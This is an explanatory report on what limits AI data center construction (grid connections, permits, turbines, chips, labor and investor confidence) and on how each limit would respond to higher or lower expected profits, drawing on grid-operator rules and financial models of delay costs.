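# Which limits on AI data center construction respond to expected profits

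## How an AI data center gets built and what it means for a limit to respond to profit

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, that houses specialized chips for training AI models and running them for customers. It differs from a conventional data center mainly in using much more electricity in the same amount of space. Servers sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two meters tall. A rack in a conventional data center commonly uses about 10 kilowatts, while a standard Nvidia rack of 72 AI chips uses more than 100, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI. Air cannot cool equipment that dense, so builders run liquid through metal plates on the chips and put large cooling units outside. People in the industry describe a site by its megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) because power is so important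 to the design. One GW is the output of a typical nuclear power plant.

In late 2026, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database can draw 20.4 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the database covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets (capital expenditure, or capex) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That total includes some spending outside AI. In the United States, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

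Builders want to go even faster. Whether higher expected profits would let them, or lower ones would slow them down, depends on which input is short and whether its suppliers can provide more of it in response to a better offer.

### From decision to running chips

A builder starts by looking for land with access to power. The land itself costs around 1% of capex, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Land with electricity available sells for much more because the price includes the value of the power supply. The builder also needs permits, in the United States typically for air quality, water and construction. Sites need the air permit because nearly all of them keep diesel generators for emergencies. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers usually pursue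 permits at several sites at once, and that specialist firms often do this work and sell the prepared site to a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies. The operator thought finding energy delayed projects more than permitting did.

A builder can get power from the grid, generate it on site, or do both, as many do. Getting a grid connection from a utility or grid operator means joining an interconnection queue (the line of projects waiting for study and approval) and then waiting for substations and lines. On-site power usually comes from gas turbines or engines. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, a $32 billion project, was planned to start on gas and take more power from the grid later. Its operator applied for a permit for ten turbines on January 11, 2025 and received it on January 22.

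Construction overlaps with all of this. Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most US markets. Large sites open in phases, so the first building can earn money while crews work on the others. After the roof goes on, crews must fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI, which tracks sites by satellite, assumes this takes 150 days unless the cooling or power equipment is visibly late.

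The chips usually arrive at the end of construction because taking delivery earlier would tie up most of the project's money in equipment the owner couldn't yet use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at $38 billion per GW of computing equipment, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking and $12 billion on buildings, land and utility works. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a 100 MW site needs about another year to reach full capacity after the first racks switch on.

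Financing runs alongside the physical work. Hyperscalers have mostly paid from their own cash flow. Companies that borrow often have to secure the money in advance, and interest then builds up during any delay, sometimes until the deal has to be renegotiated or fails.

The site search, permits, power application, equipment orders and financing can proceed at the same time. Operators also start some of them before any particular project needs them. EdgeConneX, a data center company, describes buying land, reserving power with utilities and signing purchase agreements for equipment that takes a long time to arrive. Only a few steps have to wait for others. Crews cannot install racks before there is a roof, and chips cannot run without electricity. A project therefore takes as long as its slowest chain of steps, which in much of the United States is getting power. Lovely cites an average national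 wait of four years, a figure from the property firm JLL. With that wait, a developer who broke ground and applied for power on the same day, and finished the building in about two years, would have no electricity for about two more.

The leading AI projects are faster than this. Phillips-Robins and colleagues took 20 US sites from Epoch AI's database and averaged the time from start to first operation. Sites that relied mainly on the grid took 25 months, and sites that relied mainly on on-site power took 13. They then raised these estimates to 30 and 18 months, partly because queues have lengthened and partly because the database may overrepresent unusually fast projects. The database also counts from when a company announces a site or clears the land, and by then the company may already have waited a long time for power. Build times for full gigawatt campuses vary more. GlobeSt's *A New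 Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives Epoch AI's range as just over a year to about 3.6 years. Colossus 1 in Memphis, which Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly built in 122 days, is an outlier and a poor guide to what others can do, because it ran gas turbines before the formal air permits came through.

Builders have strong reasons to hurry. In a financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay cuts the lifetime value of a 100 MW US data center worth roughly $10 billion by about $540 million, while doubling its electricity price cuts it by about $440 million. These figures rest on debatable assumptions, including a starting rental price of $10 an hour for Nvidia's GB200 chips, and the researchers trust the pattern more than any single number. The pattern explains why companies accept expensive on-site power when it is available sooner.

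### Elasticity: how much more, and how soon

Expected profit is what builders, suppliers and lenders think AI computing will earn over the life of an investment, which may be quite different from what it earns today. When expected profit rises, builders offer more for the inputs they lack. They may then get more of those inputs, or they may just pay more for the same amount. Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price sellers expect rises by one percent, over a stated number of years:

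elasticity over T years = (% change in output after T years) ÷ (% change in expected price)

Suppose the price of a piece of equipment rises by 50% and everyone expects it to stay there. After one year, the makers ship 5% more than they otherwise would have, so the one-year elasticity is 5 ÷ 50 = 0.1. After five years, they ship 60% more, so the five-year elasticity is 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2. Any description of supply as elastic or inelastic therefore needs to specify a period.

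Hannah Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* describes International Energy Agency scenarios for data center electricity use that barely differ up to 2030 and then spread apart. The base case reaches 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, and the high and low cases are within about 100 of it. Ritchie attributes the similarity to much of the supply being already fixed, because data centers take years to build and chips, other components and local power are all in short supply. These scenarios are projections, so they illustrate a slow response but are not evidence of one.

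### The binding limit

Elasticity describes one input at a time, but a data center needs all of them at once. The binding limit is the input in shortest supply at a given moment, so that more of any other input adds nothing. Take an imaginary year in which chipmakers can supply 12 GW of data centers, utilities can connect 8 GW, and builders can install 2 GW of on-site power. Grid power and on-site power can replace each other, so they add up. Chips and power cannot replace each other, so the smaller amount decides:

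min(12, 8 + 2) = 10 GW

Builders finish 10 GW that year however profitable the chips are, and chips for the other 2 GW wait.

Now suppose expected profit rises until builders offer 50% more for everything. Chip supply grows by 20%, to 14.4 GW, and on-site power grows by 50%, to 3 GW, but grid connections stay at 8 GW because utilities don't allocate them by price. Power still limits builders to 11 GW, so the extra chips add nothing. On-site power has an elasticity of 1, but it was only a fifth of the power supply, so the whole buildout grows by 10% and its elasticity is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2.

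If expected profits fell instead, and chip supply dropped by a tenth to 10.8 GW, builders would still finish 10 GW as long as the power supply stayed the same. With 5 GW of on-site power, there would be enough electricity for 13 GW, and the limit would become the 12 GW of chips.

Something like this happened on a small scale in October 2026, when Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, even though it had the money. Fitzgerald attributes the cut to late deliveries of capacity by outside firms.

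### Scarcity rent, and why suppliers hesitate

If output cannot grow quickly, a higher price mostly makes existing sellers richer. Scarcity rent is the part of a price above the amount needed to get the seller to supply the good. For example, if a developer would sell a plot with a working 100 MW grid connection for $50 million, but rival buyers bid it up to $200 million, the extra $150 million is scarcity rent. The rent could be much higher if the plot lets a buyer open a year sooner, since the Carnegie estimate implies that the buyer could then pay up to about $540 million extra and be no worse off.

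Paying the rent does not by itself add megawatts, because the plot and its power connection already existed. For the same reason, a falling price may reduce the rent for a long time before any seller withdraws.

Rent can draw in new supply later if suppliers believe it will last. Suppose a manufacturer is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on a factory that takes three years to build and then runs for ten. The factory would earn $100 million a year at ordinary prices and $400 million at boom prices, and the manufacturer requires a 10% annual return. If prices are ordinary throughout, the ten years of earnings are worth about $460 million today, far less than the factory costs. If the boom lasts five years from now, which includes the factory's first two years of operation, the earnings are worth about $850 million, which is still too little. If it lasts six years, they are worth about $1,020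 million, just enough to justify building the factory.

Today's price is the same in all of these cases. A manufacturer that has seen booms end early may reasonably refuse to build a factory even while customers are asking for more, but a buyer who signs a six-year contract at the boom price can persuade it to start.

### Five kinds of response and three grades

The quickest response is to use existing plants and equipment more heavily. For example, utilities size the power grid for a few peak hours, so much of it stands idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI guide, that the US grid could use 76 GW of spare capacity if data centers partly shut down at peak times, giving up 0.25% of their annual energy use. Ostrovsky adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

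Beyond that, existing suppliers can expand, which depends on the factory calculation above. New companies can also enter, often from related industries, and may build capacity that established makers avoid adding for fear of lowering their own prices. But they need time to learn the product and win customers.

Buyers can turn to substitutes, such as gas turbines in place of a grid connection. Price matters a great deal because a substitute is usually something buyers had rejected as too expensive. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, have a lead time (the wait between ordering and use) of only three to four months, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. But they cost significantly more than other on-site sources, so they make sense only for a builder who expects to earn a lot from opening early.

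Finally, one buyer can outbid other users for existing supply. This doesn't increase the world's total, but it can give the winner much more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, one of the frontier labs that train the most capable models, increased its computing power about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI computing tripled. OpenAI's share of the total therefore rose by about a third.

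How far and how fast these responses go puts each limit on construction into one of three grades:

- **Responds within about a year.** Higher expected profit brings noticeably more of the input in roughly twelve months, usually because spare plant or a ready substitute exists.
- **Responds within several years.** Little happens at first, and then new factories or power plants open. The equipment with elasticities of 0.1 after one year and 1.2 after five belongs here.
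- **Barely responds to price.** Even after many years a better offer brings little more, because something other than price decides the quantity, such as a law, a vote or a queue that takes projects in order of application.

A grade describes an input at a particular time and place. Gas turbines in stock can reach a site within months, but once the stock is gone and the production lines are full, the next turbine may need a new factory.

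## Three views of what holds construction back

People who build, finance and study data centers disagree about what most limits construction, and so about what higher or lower profits would change. Some think the limit is time, because grids, permits and heavy equipment take years that extra money barely shortens. Others think companies can spend their way around most shortages, at least of electricity, and that chips are the harder problem. Still others think the limit is investor confidence, because spending near $1 trillion a year lasts only while investors expect a return. Few of the people below hold just one of these views, and some of the best evidence for each comes from someone arguing for another.

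### Time is the limit

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. According to CSIS, developers care far more about speed-to-power, the time a site waits for electricity, than about the price of power or land. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, that wait has been as long as seven years. CSIS considers chips a lesser constraint than electricity because hyperscalers already own more of them than they can plug in.

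On this view, builders can't simply pay for more electricity. US power plants have 172 GW more rated capacity than in 2010, but planners count only the part they can rely on when demand peaks. PJM, the largest US grid operator, counts 84% of a coal plant's rating and 13% of a solar farm's. As wind and solar replaced coal, the dependable total stopped growing. CSIS concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable power in the same region. Gas plants are the quickest way to add it, and crews can build one in as little as a year. But the makers of large turbines have orders stretching past 2028, so a developer who ordered a plant in 2025 would probably not have it running before 2030.

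Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. It argues that America has enough electricity but cannot get it to the right places. Grid operators study connection requests in the order they arrive and charge almost nothing for a place in line, so a project worth billions cannot move ahead of a marginal one. The low price also encourages developers to file speculative requests, or to ask to connect the same project at several sites. These extra requests lengthen the queue and make costs and dates harder to predict, which gives developers a reason to file even more. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they submitted since 2000, and a withdrawal can force the operator to redo its studies of the projects behind it.

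Those figures are for power plants, whose median wait rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Data centers wait in a separate but similar queue. In October 2025, data centers asking to connect in Texas added up to 143.5 GW, though many of them will never be built. The state's main grid had never served more than 85.9 GW in total.

If CSIS is right that dependable capacity has run out, a faster queue would help only a little until new plants open. Works in Progress instead blames the queue itself. Price has no effect there because of a rule, which regulators could change to let builders bid for places. In Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck*, Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin takes a position close to that of Works in Progress, attributing the shortage to large sites growing faster than local grid upgrades and approvals.

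Well-funded buyers have said much the same. Works in Progress quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang predicting that power will limit every future data center. This is decent evidence, though executives who complain about power are also asking governments for faster permits and cheaper electricity.

### Money finds a way round

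The best-known reply is Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), by Anson Ho and three colleagues. Its main point is that chips in a leading AI data center cost roughly ten times as much as power. If a company spends $10 on chips for every $1 on electricity, tripling its power bill raises the total from $11 to $13, an 18% increase that is hardly a reason to cancel. A company that can absorb that increase can afford substitutes for a grid connection, such as small gas turbines, solar panels with batteries, or an agreement to cut its use when the grid is busiest. Epoch AI expects power shortages to add months, not years, to construction times.

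This group also thinks flat demand is the likelier reason US power capacity hardly grew for decades, though many people take the slow growth as a sign that the country can no longer build. Epoch AI notes that real electricity prices were flat too, and they should have risen if Americans had wanted more power and failed to get it. CSIS agrees that demand was flat but worries that utilities and regulators have organized themselves around flat demand for a generation and will be slow to change.

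*Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a Dwarkesh Podcast essay by the show's host and the AI forecaster Romeo Dean, applies the same reasoning to suppliers. The three largest turbine makers expected to earn about $100 billion over five years from 100 GW of turbines, and their combined capital spending was about $5 billion a year. If hyperscalers paid double for the turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that spending. Doubling the cost of power generation would raise a data center's total cost by only about 7%.

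Whether that is worth it depends on how much time it saves. The essay puts chips at 60–70% of the cost and assumes they lose all their value in three years, so each month that finished chips sit without power wastes about 1.8% of the project's cost. Doubling the generation budget then pays off if it saves four months. If chips last six years, as some cloud companies assume, it has to save about eight. Both figures assume the owner has already bought the chips. An owner who can postpone the purchase loses the profit from those months instead, so the extra payment is more attractive when expected profits are higher.

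Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he says an H100, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. He says doubling the price of power raises that to about $1.50, while some AI labs were paying as much as $2.40 an hour to rent one.

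Patel was answering Elon Musk, who argues an extreme form of the time view. Musk holds that turbine makers have sold out of certain blades beyond 2030 and that nobody could get permits for hundreds of gigawatts on Earth, so he proposes putting data centers in orbit. Patel replied that builders have many other machines to choose from, including ship engines and fuel cells, and can make do with bad ones: "Just be inefficient. It's fine." On permits, he said that America has 50 states and that permits are easier to get in some of them, such as Texas, than in Tennessee.

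People in this group do not think money can remove every limit. Dean and his co-author suspect that labor could become the worst shortage. OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene has employed more than 5,000 people, and at that rate 100 GW would take about 417,000. The United States has 800,000 electricians. Dean and his co-author expect high salaries to draw in enough workers for a few years.

Chips are the larger exception. A grid connection has a dozen substitutes, each a bit worse, but an advanced chip factory has no comparable range of substitutes. Patel estimates that a factory takes two to three years to build, while a data center can take under one. He forecasts that by 2028 or 2029 the tightest limit will be ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of machines for printing the finest circuits.

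TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, has heard the same from its customers. In the transcript of the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, recalls asking cloud companies whether they would have enough electricity. They replied that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that TSMC should deal with that first. Customers have good reason to tell a supplier that its product is holding them up, so the remark is weaker evidence than it looks. They also told Wei that they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier. That fits the time view rather well. Companies that began around 2020 have electricity, but the remark doesn't show that a company that began in 2025 would have it too.

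### Confidence is the limit

Epoch AI ends its argument about power by saying that the most important question is whether people will be willing to spend on AI. If buyers can always pay for a substitute, the limit is how much money they have or can borrow.

Three executives made this case on a panel that The Information wrote up as partner content under the headline "Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck". All three have an interest in the subject, since their companies raise large sums to rent out AI computing. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that capital markets will always fund a project if a customer with a strong credit rating has signed a contract for it. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius described a deal in which Meta promised to buy whatever computing Nebius failed to sell to others, so that Nebius could borrow on the strength of Meta's credit. Meta then takes on the risk that AI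 won't be profitable. Charles Fisher of Lambda was closer to the time view than the headline suggests. He thought the difficulty could be "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", since customers appear faster than anyone can build.

Money can disappear quickly when the last bet in such a chain looks doubtful. Patel says that for about four months, computing providers refused to sign with OpenAI because they didn't believe it could pay. After OpenAI raised $110 billion, the same companies were eager to make deals, though nothing physical had changed.

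Suppliers' doubts about demand also affect what they build, often years before a shortage appears. Patel says the frontier labs know they need some amount X, while Nvidia plans for slightly less and some companies further up the supply chain plan for half. Wei admitted to being "very nervous" about spending $52–56 billion in 2026 in case the demand wasn't real. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, the analyst Ben Thompson traces the chip shortage that Patel emphasizes to this caution. TSMC's capital spending fell slightly in both 2023 and 2024, just after ChatGPT's release, while its customers were raising theirs. Because factories take two to three years to build, the lower spending limited supply in 2026. Thompson considers TSMC's caution rational, because an empty factory costs nearly as much as a full one, and thinks only a serious competitor would persuade it to take more risk.

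EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports a forecast from the research firm TrendForce that nine cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025. Financial analysts expect spending to level off after 2027. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which covers a different group of companies, puts spending at $777 billion in 2026, about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year from 2028 to 2030. Analysts may just be reluctant to guess so far ahead, but a manufacturer deciding in 2026 whether to build a factory that would open in 2029 could take the flat forecast as a warning.

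Companies need revenue to keep spending. Goldman Sachs strategists think the five largest US hyperscalers need about $300 billion a year from AI in the coming years to break even, according to *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah.

Some writers on AI forecasting extend the argument from construction to the arrival of advanced AI. They reason that a recession or a fall in share prices would make investors ask for profits sooner. Frontier labs would then move staff and computing from research to products, and progress would slow. Others reply that Google can pay for its research out of profits from search and advertising, and that governments afraid of losing a race might step in. Dean and his co-author sketched a scenario in which growth in AI investment collapses around 2029 and settles at 5% a year from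 2032. It is a thought experiment with made-up numbers, not a forecast.

### Where the views agree

All three groups accept that buyers want more computing than they can get and that the price of electricity hardly matters to them. In late 2025 executives at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all told investors that demand for AI computing exceeded supply or was growing as fast as they could build. CSIS and Epoch AI both cite xAI's site in Memphis. CSIS uses it to show how scarce grid power has become, because xAI rented gas generators at a far higher unit cost to avoid the wait. Epoch AI takes it as proof that a determined buyer can get power quickly. Both are right about Memphis. According to Works in Progress, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened, and xAI installed 422 MW of turbines. But one site can't show whether 50 companies could do the same in the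 same year, since they would be competing for the same turbines.

Some of the disagreement arises because the sources measure different quantities. The seven years that CSIS reports is the longest wait for a grid connection in the most crowded region. Epoch AI's "months" is the delay that remains after a builder has moved elsewhere or generated its own power, so both estimates could be correct.

The scarcest input has also changed more than once. Epoch AI's own *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) ranked power as the limit likely to bind first, with chip manufacturing second. According to Patel, the tightest constraint moved from advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one AI chip, to power and data centers, and then back to chips. A view that was right in 2024 may therefore be out of date in 2026.

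### The questions that divide them

The views differ most in what they imply about a change in expected profit:

| View | If expected profit rises | If expected profit falls |
|---|---|---|
| Time is the limit | Builders pay more for sites and equipment, and construction barely speeds up for years | Scarcity rents shrink first, and construction continues at nearly the same pace |
| Money finds a way round | On-site power grows quickly, and chip supply grows after several years | Builders give up the expensive substitutes first and accept longer waits |
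| Confidence is the limit | Loans, contracts and new factories all increase | Companies that borrow stop early, and suppliers cancel expansions |

Evidence on five questions can help decide between them.

- Does money shorten public approvals? A rich developer may wait as long as a poor one for the same grid connection and still get electricity sooner, by moving to another state or buying turbines. The time view needs those escapes to be narrow, or to close as more builders use them.
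- Do suppliers expand? Turbine makers built factories for a boom in the early 2000s and nearly went bankrupt when it ended, and TSMC held back after 2022. It matters whether they have since changed their minds, and how long new capacity takes to reach buyers.
- Can AI companies bid chips away from other users? If they can, a frontier lab may grow even while the world's total supply does not. Patel thinks little is left to take from phones and computers, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix.
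- Does credit keep pace? Hyperscalers can draw on their own cash flow, but the confidence view becomes more plausible as more of the spending depends on lenders.
- Does less spending delay AI? Fewer data centers would mean slower progress only if the missing ones would have done work that advances the technology. A lab short of computing could also serve fewer customers and keep its research going.

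## Does money shorten the wait for a grid connection or a permit?

Data centers and power plants connect to the grid through separate procedures, with different rules about who waits and who pays. Both affect a data center's builder, because a connected data center still needs power plants in the region to supply it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the transmission of electricity between US states. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes how the two procedures work in PJM, whose grid covers 13 states.

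### How a data center and a power plant join the grid

A developer who wants to connect a data center in PJM's region usually applies to the local utility. The utility follows its own procedures to study whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and PJM does further planning for the wider grid. PJM keeps no queue for data centers. According to PJM (2026), utilities report each year the large projects they expect, and PJM judges how likely these are to go ahead when it updates its regional forecast. Twelve utilities presented such requests in September 2026.

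If the data center needs a new line or substation, the utility normally adds the work to its local plan, and PJM checks only that it won't cause harm elsewhere on the grid. Customers throughout the utility's zone then share the cost through their transmission rates. When several large projects together require a bigger regional line, PJM charges half the cost to the whole region in proportion to peak demand, and half to the zones according to how much they use the line. Once crews finish the upgrades, the utility energizes the connection and the owner increases the load as racks arrive.

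The developer of a power plant applies to PJM directly. PJM groups these requests into cycles and studies each group together in three rounds. After each round, developers review their estimated share of the costs and either stay or withdraw. Those who stay negotiate an agreement and pay the full cost of the minimum upgrades that the grid needs only because of their project. If several projects cause the same problem, PJM divides the cost according to how much each contributes. A company that asks PJM directly for transmission service to a new load goes through the same studies.

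A power plant pays for the grid upgrades it requires, while a data center that connects through its utility shares much of the cost with other electricity customers. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of load growth, mostly from data centers, in the zone served by the Virginia utility Dominion had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

### Current waits in PJM, Texas and Britain

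In November 2026, PJM (2026) said it needs two years to study a new power plant, or transmission service for a large customer, and proposed cutting this to one. But studies are only part of the wait. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that in 2024 US power plants larger than 20 MW had a median wait of 30 months for approval and another 35 months to begin commercial operation. For plants completed in 2007, the period after approval was 11 months. If PJM's studies took one year instead of two, and the later steps still took 35 months, the total would fall from 59 months to 47, or by about a fifth.

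ERCOT, which runs the main grid in Texas, moves power plants through its queue faster than any other US operator, according to Works in Progress. This is largely because of a policy called connect and manage, which lets a plant start before crews finish all the upgrades if it agrees to turn off when the grid is most crowded. Other US grids offer a similar choice, but developers there request the slower, guaranteed service for 87% of capacity. Many would rather wait because those grids pay plants to be available when demand is high, and only plants with guaranteed service qualify.

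For data centers the Texas line is harder to read, because so many of the requests are speculative.

In Britain, the wait for a grid connection is roughly three years in Scotland and can be five or more elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimated how long a typical data center takes to go from project approval to first operation in several countries, counting both sites that use the grid and sites that generate their own power. Their estimates are 24 months for the United States, 34 for the United Kingdom and 42 for Germany, where a crowded grid has reportedly sent some developers to Belgium. They have only moderate-to-low confidence in the figures outside the United States, and all the figures exclude the search for a site and early planning.

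### Why a place in line is not for sale

US regulators shaped the queue rules in the early 2000s, when they worried that utilities would favor their own plants over those of new competitors. Taking requests in order of arrival seemed simple and fair, and it had few drawbacks because the grid had plenty of room. Federal law still forbids transmission terms that are "unduly discriminatory or preferential", so FERC would have to approve any scheme to sell priority to the highest bidder. Grid operators also have little reason to propose one, because they do not seek a profit and cover their costs with a small fee on electricity sales.

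Grid connection rules now favor developers with money a little more than they used to. Grid operators have raised deposits and made developers prove that they have land, and PJM now takes requests on a "first-ready, first-served" basis. But these rules test whether a project is serious, and a project worth $10 billion that passes gets no more priority than one worth $100 million.

Speculative requests lengthen the wait mainly because the operator has to restudy later projects when one withdraws. Its computer model for those projects includes upgrades that the withdrawn project needed and that nobody will now build. Works in Progress describes a 242 MW wind farm whose upgrade bill rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after such a restudy, when it was already running. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came just after the initial study, when developers first saw the cost. Studying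 projects in groups has reduced the problem, since one withdrawal matters less in a large group.

Higher expected profits probably add to the queue for grid connections. If data centers become more valuable, more landowners and developers will file requests in the hope of selling a site, and each hyperscaler will have more reason to apply in several places at once. The number of engineers studying the requests does not automatically rise with the number of requests, so the wait could get longer.

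Works in Progress proposes that grid operators set aside a few places for faster study each year and auction them to developers already waiting. The bids would reflect things developers know about their projects that officials cannot easily score, such as whether the neighbors are angry. Some operators already have a faster track but choose projects by administrative rules. PJM (2026) lists one that FERC has accepted, which considers up to ten large new or expanded plants a year. The queue that PJM reopened in 2026 had 811 applications totaling 220 GW, according to ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*.

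Auctioning priority for grid connections would probably help power plants more than data centers. Most power plant requests eventually fail, so putting the strong ones first could bring plants into service sooner. Data centers would mostly bid against each other, since they account for 30 GW of the 32 GW by which PJM expects its peak demand to grow between 2024 and 2030. The auction would change which data centers open first but have little effect on the total, unless grid operators spent the proceeds on faster studies or more lines.

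### What a year of delay costs

The financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimates how much a builder should be willing to pay to skip the wait. It describes a hypothetical 100 MW data center in each of ten countries, filled with Nvidia's GB200 chips that are in use 70% of the time. A hyperscaler pays for the data center out of its own cash flow, runs it for twelve years and replaces the chips every four years. The researchers averaged two cases, one in which the owner runs gas turbines or engines on site until the grid connection arrives, and one in which the owner waits for the grid before opening.

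For the United States they found these losses:

| Change | Loss in life cycle value |
|---|---|
| 3-month delay | $178 million |
| 6-month delay | $353 million |
| 1-year delay | $543 million |
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| Electricity price up 50% | $221 million |
| Electricity price up 100% | $441 million |

The model calculates life cycle value by subtracting capital spending, running costs and taxes from revenue, then discounting the result to today at 6% a year after inflation. It then adds a terminal value, the price the site might sell for after twelve years, which the researchers set at eight times its average annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. Discounting cuts that price by about half, so the terminal value adds about four years of average earnings. Much of the $10 billion therefore depends on the data center selling for a good price when it is twelve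 years old.

Because life cycle value is a net figure, the $543 million already allows for the fact that a late site also buys its chips late. Most of it is simply the cost of receiving the same money a year later. With a discount rate of 6%, an asset worth $10 billion loses about $570 million when all its cash flows move back by a year:

10 billion − (10 billion ÷ 1.06) ≈ 0.57 billion

The figure would be higher for an owner who had already bought the chips, or for a company that pays more than 6% for its capital. It also leaves out the advantage an AI company gains from training a model before its rivals. The financial model may understate the one-year loss because it discounts by whole years, so a small extra delay can push the chip purchase into the next year and make the site look more valuable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge this effect. Four three-month delays would cost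 about $710 million, compared with $543 million for a single one-year delay.

A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now." A company that believed the $543 million figure should pay up to about $5.4 million per megawatt to open a year earlier. Or it could accept electricity at about 2.2 times the current price for the life of the site, since doubling the price would cost only $441 million.

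This willingness to pay rises and falls with expected profit. In the same model, 5% more revenue raises life cycle value by about 8.5%. If revenue rose by 10%, value would rise by roughly 17%, and so would the cost of a year's delay, to about $635 million. Builders are therefore eager to pay for speed, but how much time they can save depends on what is available to buy.

### What money can buy

A builder with money can buy a site that already has a connection. The Carnegie researchers estimate that ordinary land for a 100 MW data center costs at most about $61 million, based on an average of $244,000 an acre and a generous 250 acres. Anything much above that is payment for the connection. High prices encourage specialist firms to prepare more sites, but those firms have to apply to the same utilities and wait for the same substations. In the short run, the buyer mainly takes a site that someone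 else would have used.

Something similar now exists for power plants. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026) let PJM create a separate process for transferring a closing plant's connection rights to its replacement. A company can therefore connect a new plant to the grid without joining the main queue, but only where an old plant is shutting down.

Paying for upgrades can address only some causes of delay. If a utility hesitates to build a substation because it fears the data center will never open, a customer can remove that fear by guaranteeing the cost. FERC has asked PJM to consider standard agreements of this sort, partly to protect other customers. But the money does not make crews build faster, and the wait for heavy equipment such as transformers is a separate limit.

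Deposits are supposed to discourage speculative requests for grid connections. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator in the central United States, charges large loads a $10,000 application fee and a $100,000 study deposit, plus $200,000 if the site needs a more detailed electrical study. The local utility may ask for another $25,000. FERC approved the charges in January 2026 and found that they would discourage speculative requests. They may well discourage a land speculator who files fifty requests at once, but they are tiny for a hyperscaler. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs about $540 million, roughly 1,600 times the $335,000 total, so a spare request would be worth filing even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a year. Deterring a company with a one-in-ten chance would take a deposit of about $54 million.

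### Agreeing to switch off

The most promising trade for a faster grid connection is to accept interruptions, since a customer who promises to use little power at peak hours needs fewer upgrades. *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study by Tyler Norris and colleagues, estimates that the US grid has 76 GW to spare for such customers if they cut their annual energy use by 0.25%, which equals about 22 hours at full power.

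In the Carnegie model, a 100 MW site at full capacity earns nearly $200 million a month at first, or about $270,000 an hour. At that rate, losing 22 hours a year would cost the owner roughly $6 million annually, or about $50 million over twelve years, discounted at 6%. A single month of delay costs about as much. The cost of the lost hours is probably lower than this, because chip rental prices fall as chips age and the owner could run backup generators during some of those hours. An interruptible connection is therefore worth accepting if it saves more than about a month.

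The bargain looks good, and the main reason it isn't more common seems to be that many grid operators didn't offer it. FERC noted in its June 2026 order that PJM had no service for large loads willing to limit their use, except those sharing a site with a power plant. SPP introduced its version only that month. Its conditional service lets a large load connect before the region has built the lines or secured the plants to serve it fully, but SPP may cut off the load whenever power or transmission runs short. The service lasts for up to seven years, which gives the customer a reason to arrange a permanent supply. SPP also requires that the transmission operator be able to disconnect a large load remotely.

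The 22 hours may be too optimistic for a service like that, because SPP has made no promise about how often it will interrupt these customers. A data center that lost power for hundreds of hours would need its own generators, which brings back the problem of buying them. Still, there are signs of interest, such as Google's statement in March 2026 that it was building 1 GW of flexible demand into its utility contracts in the South and Midwest.

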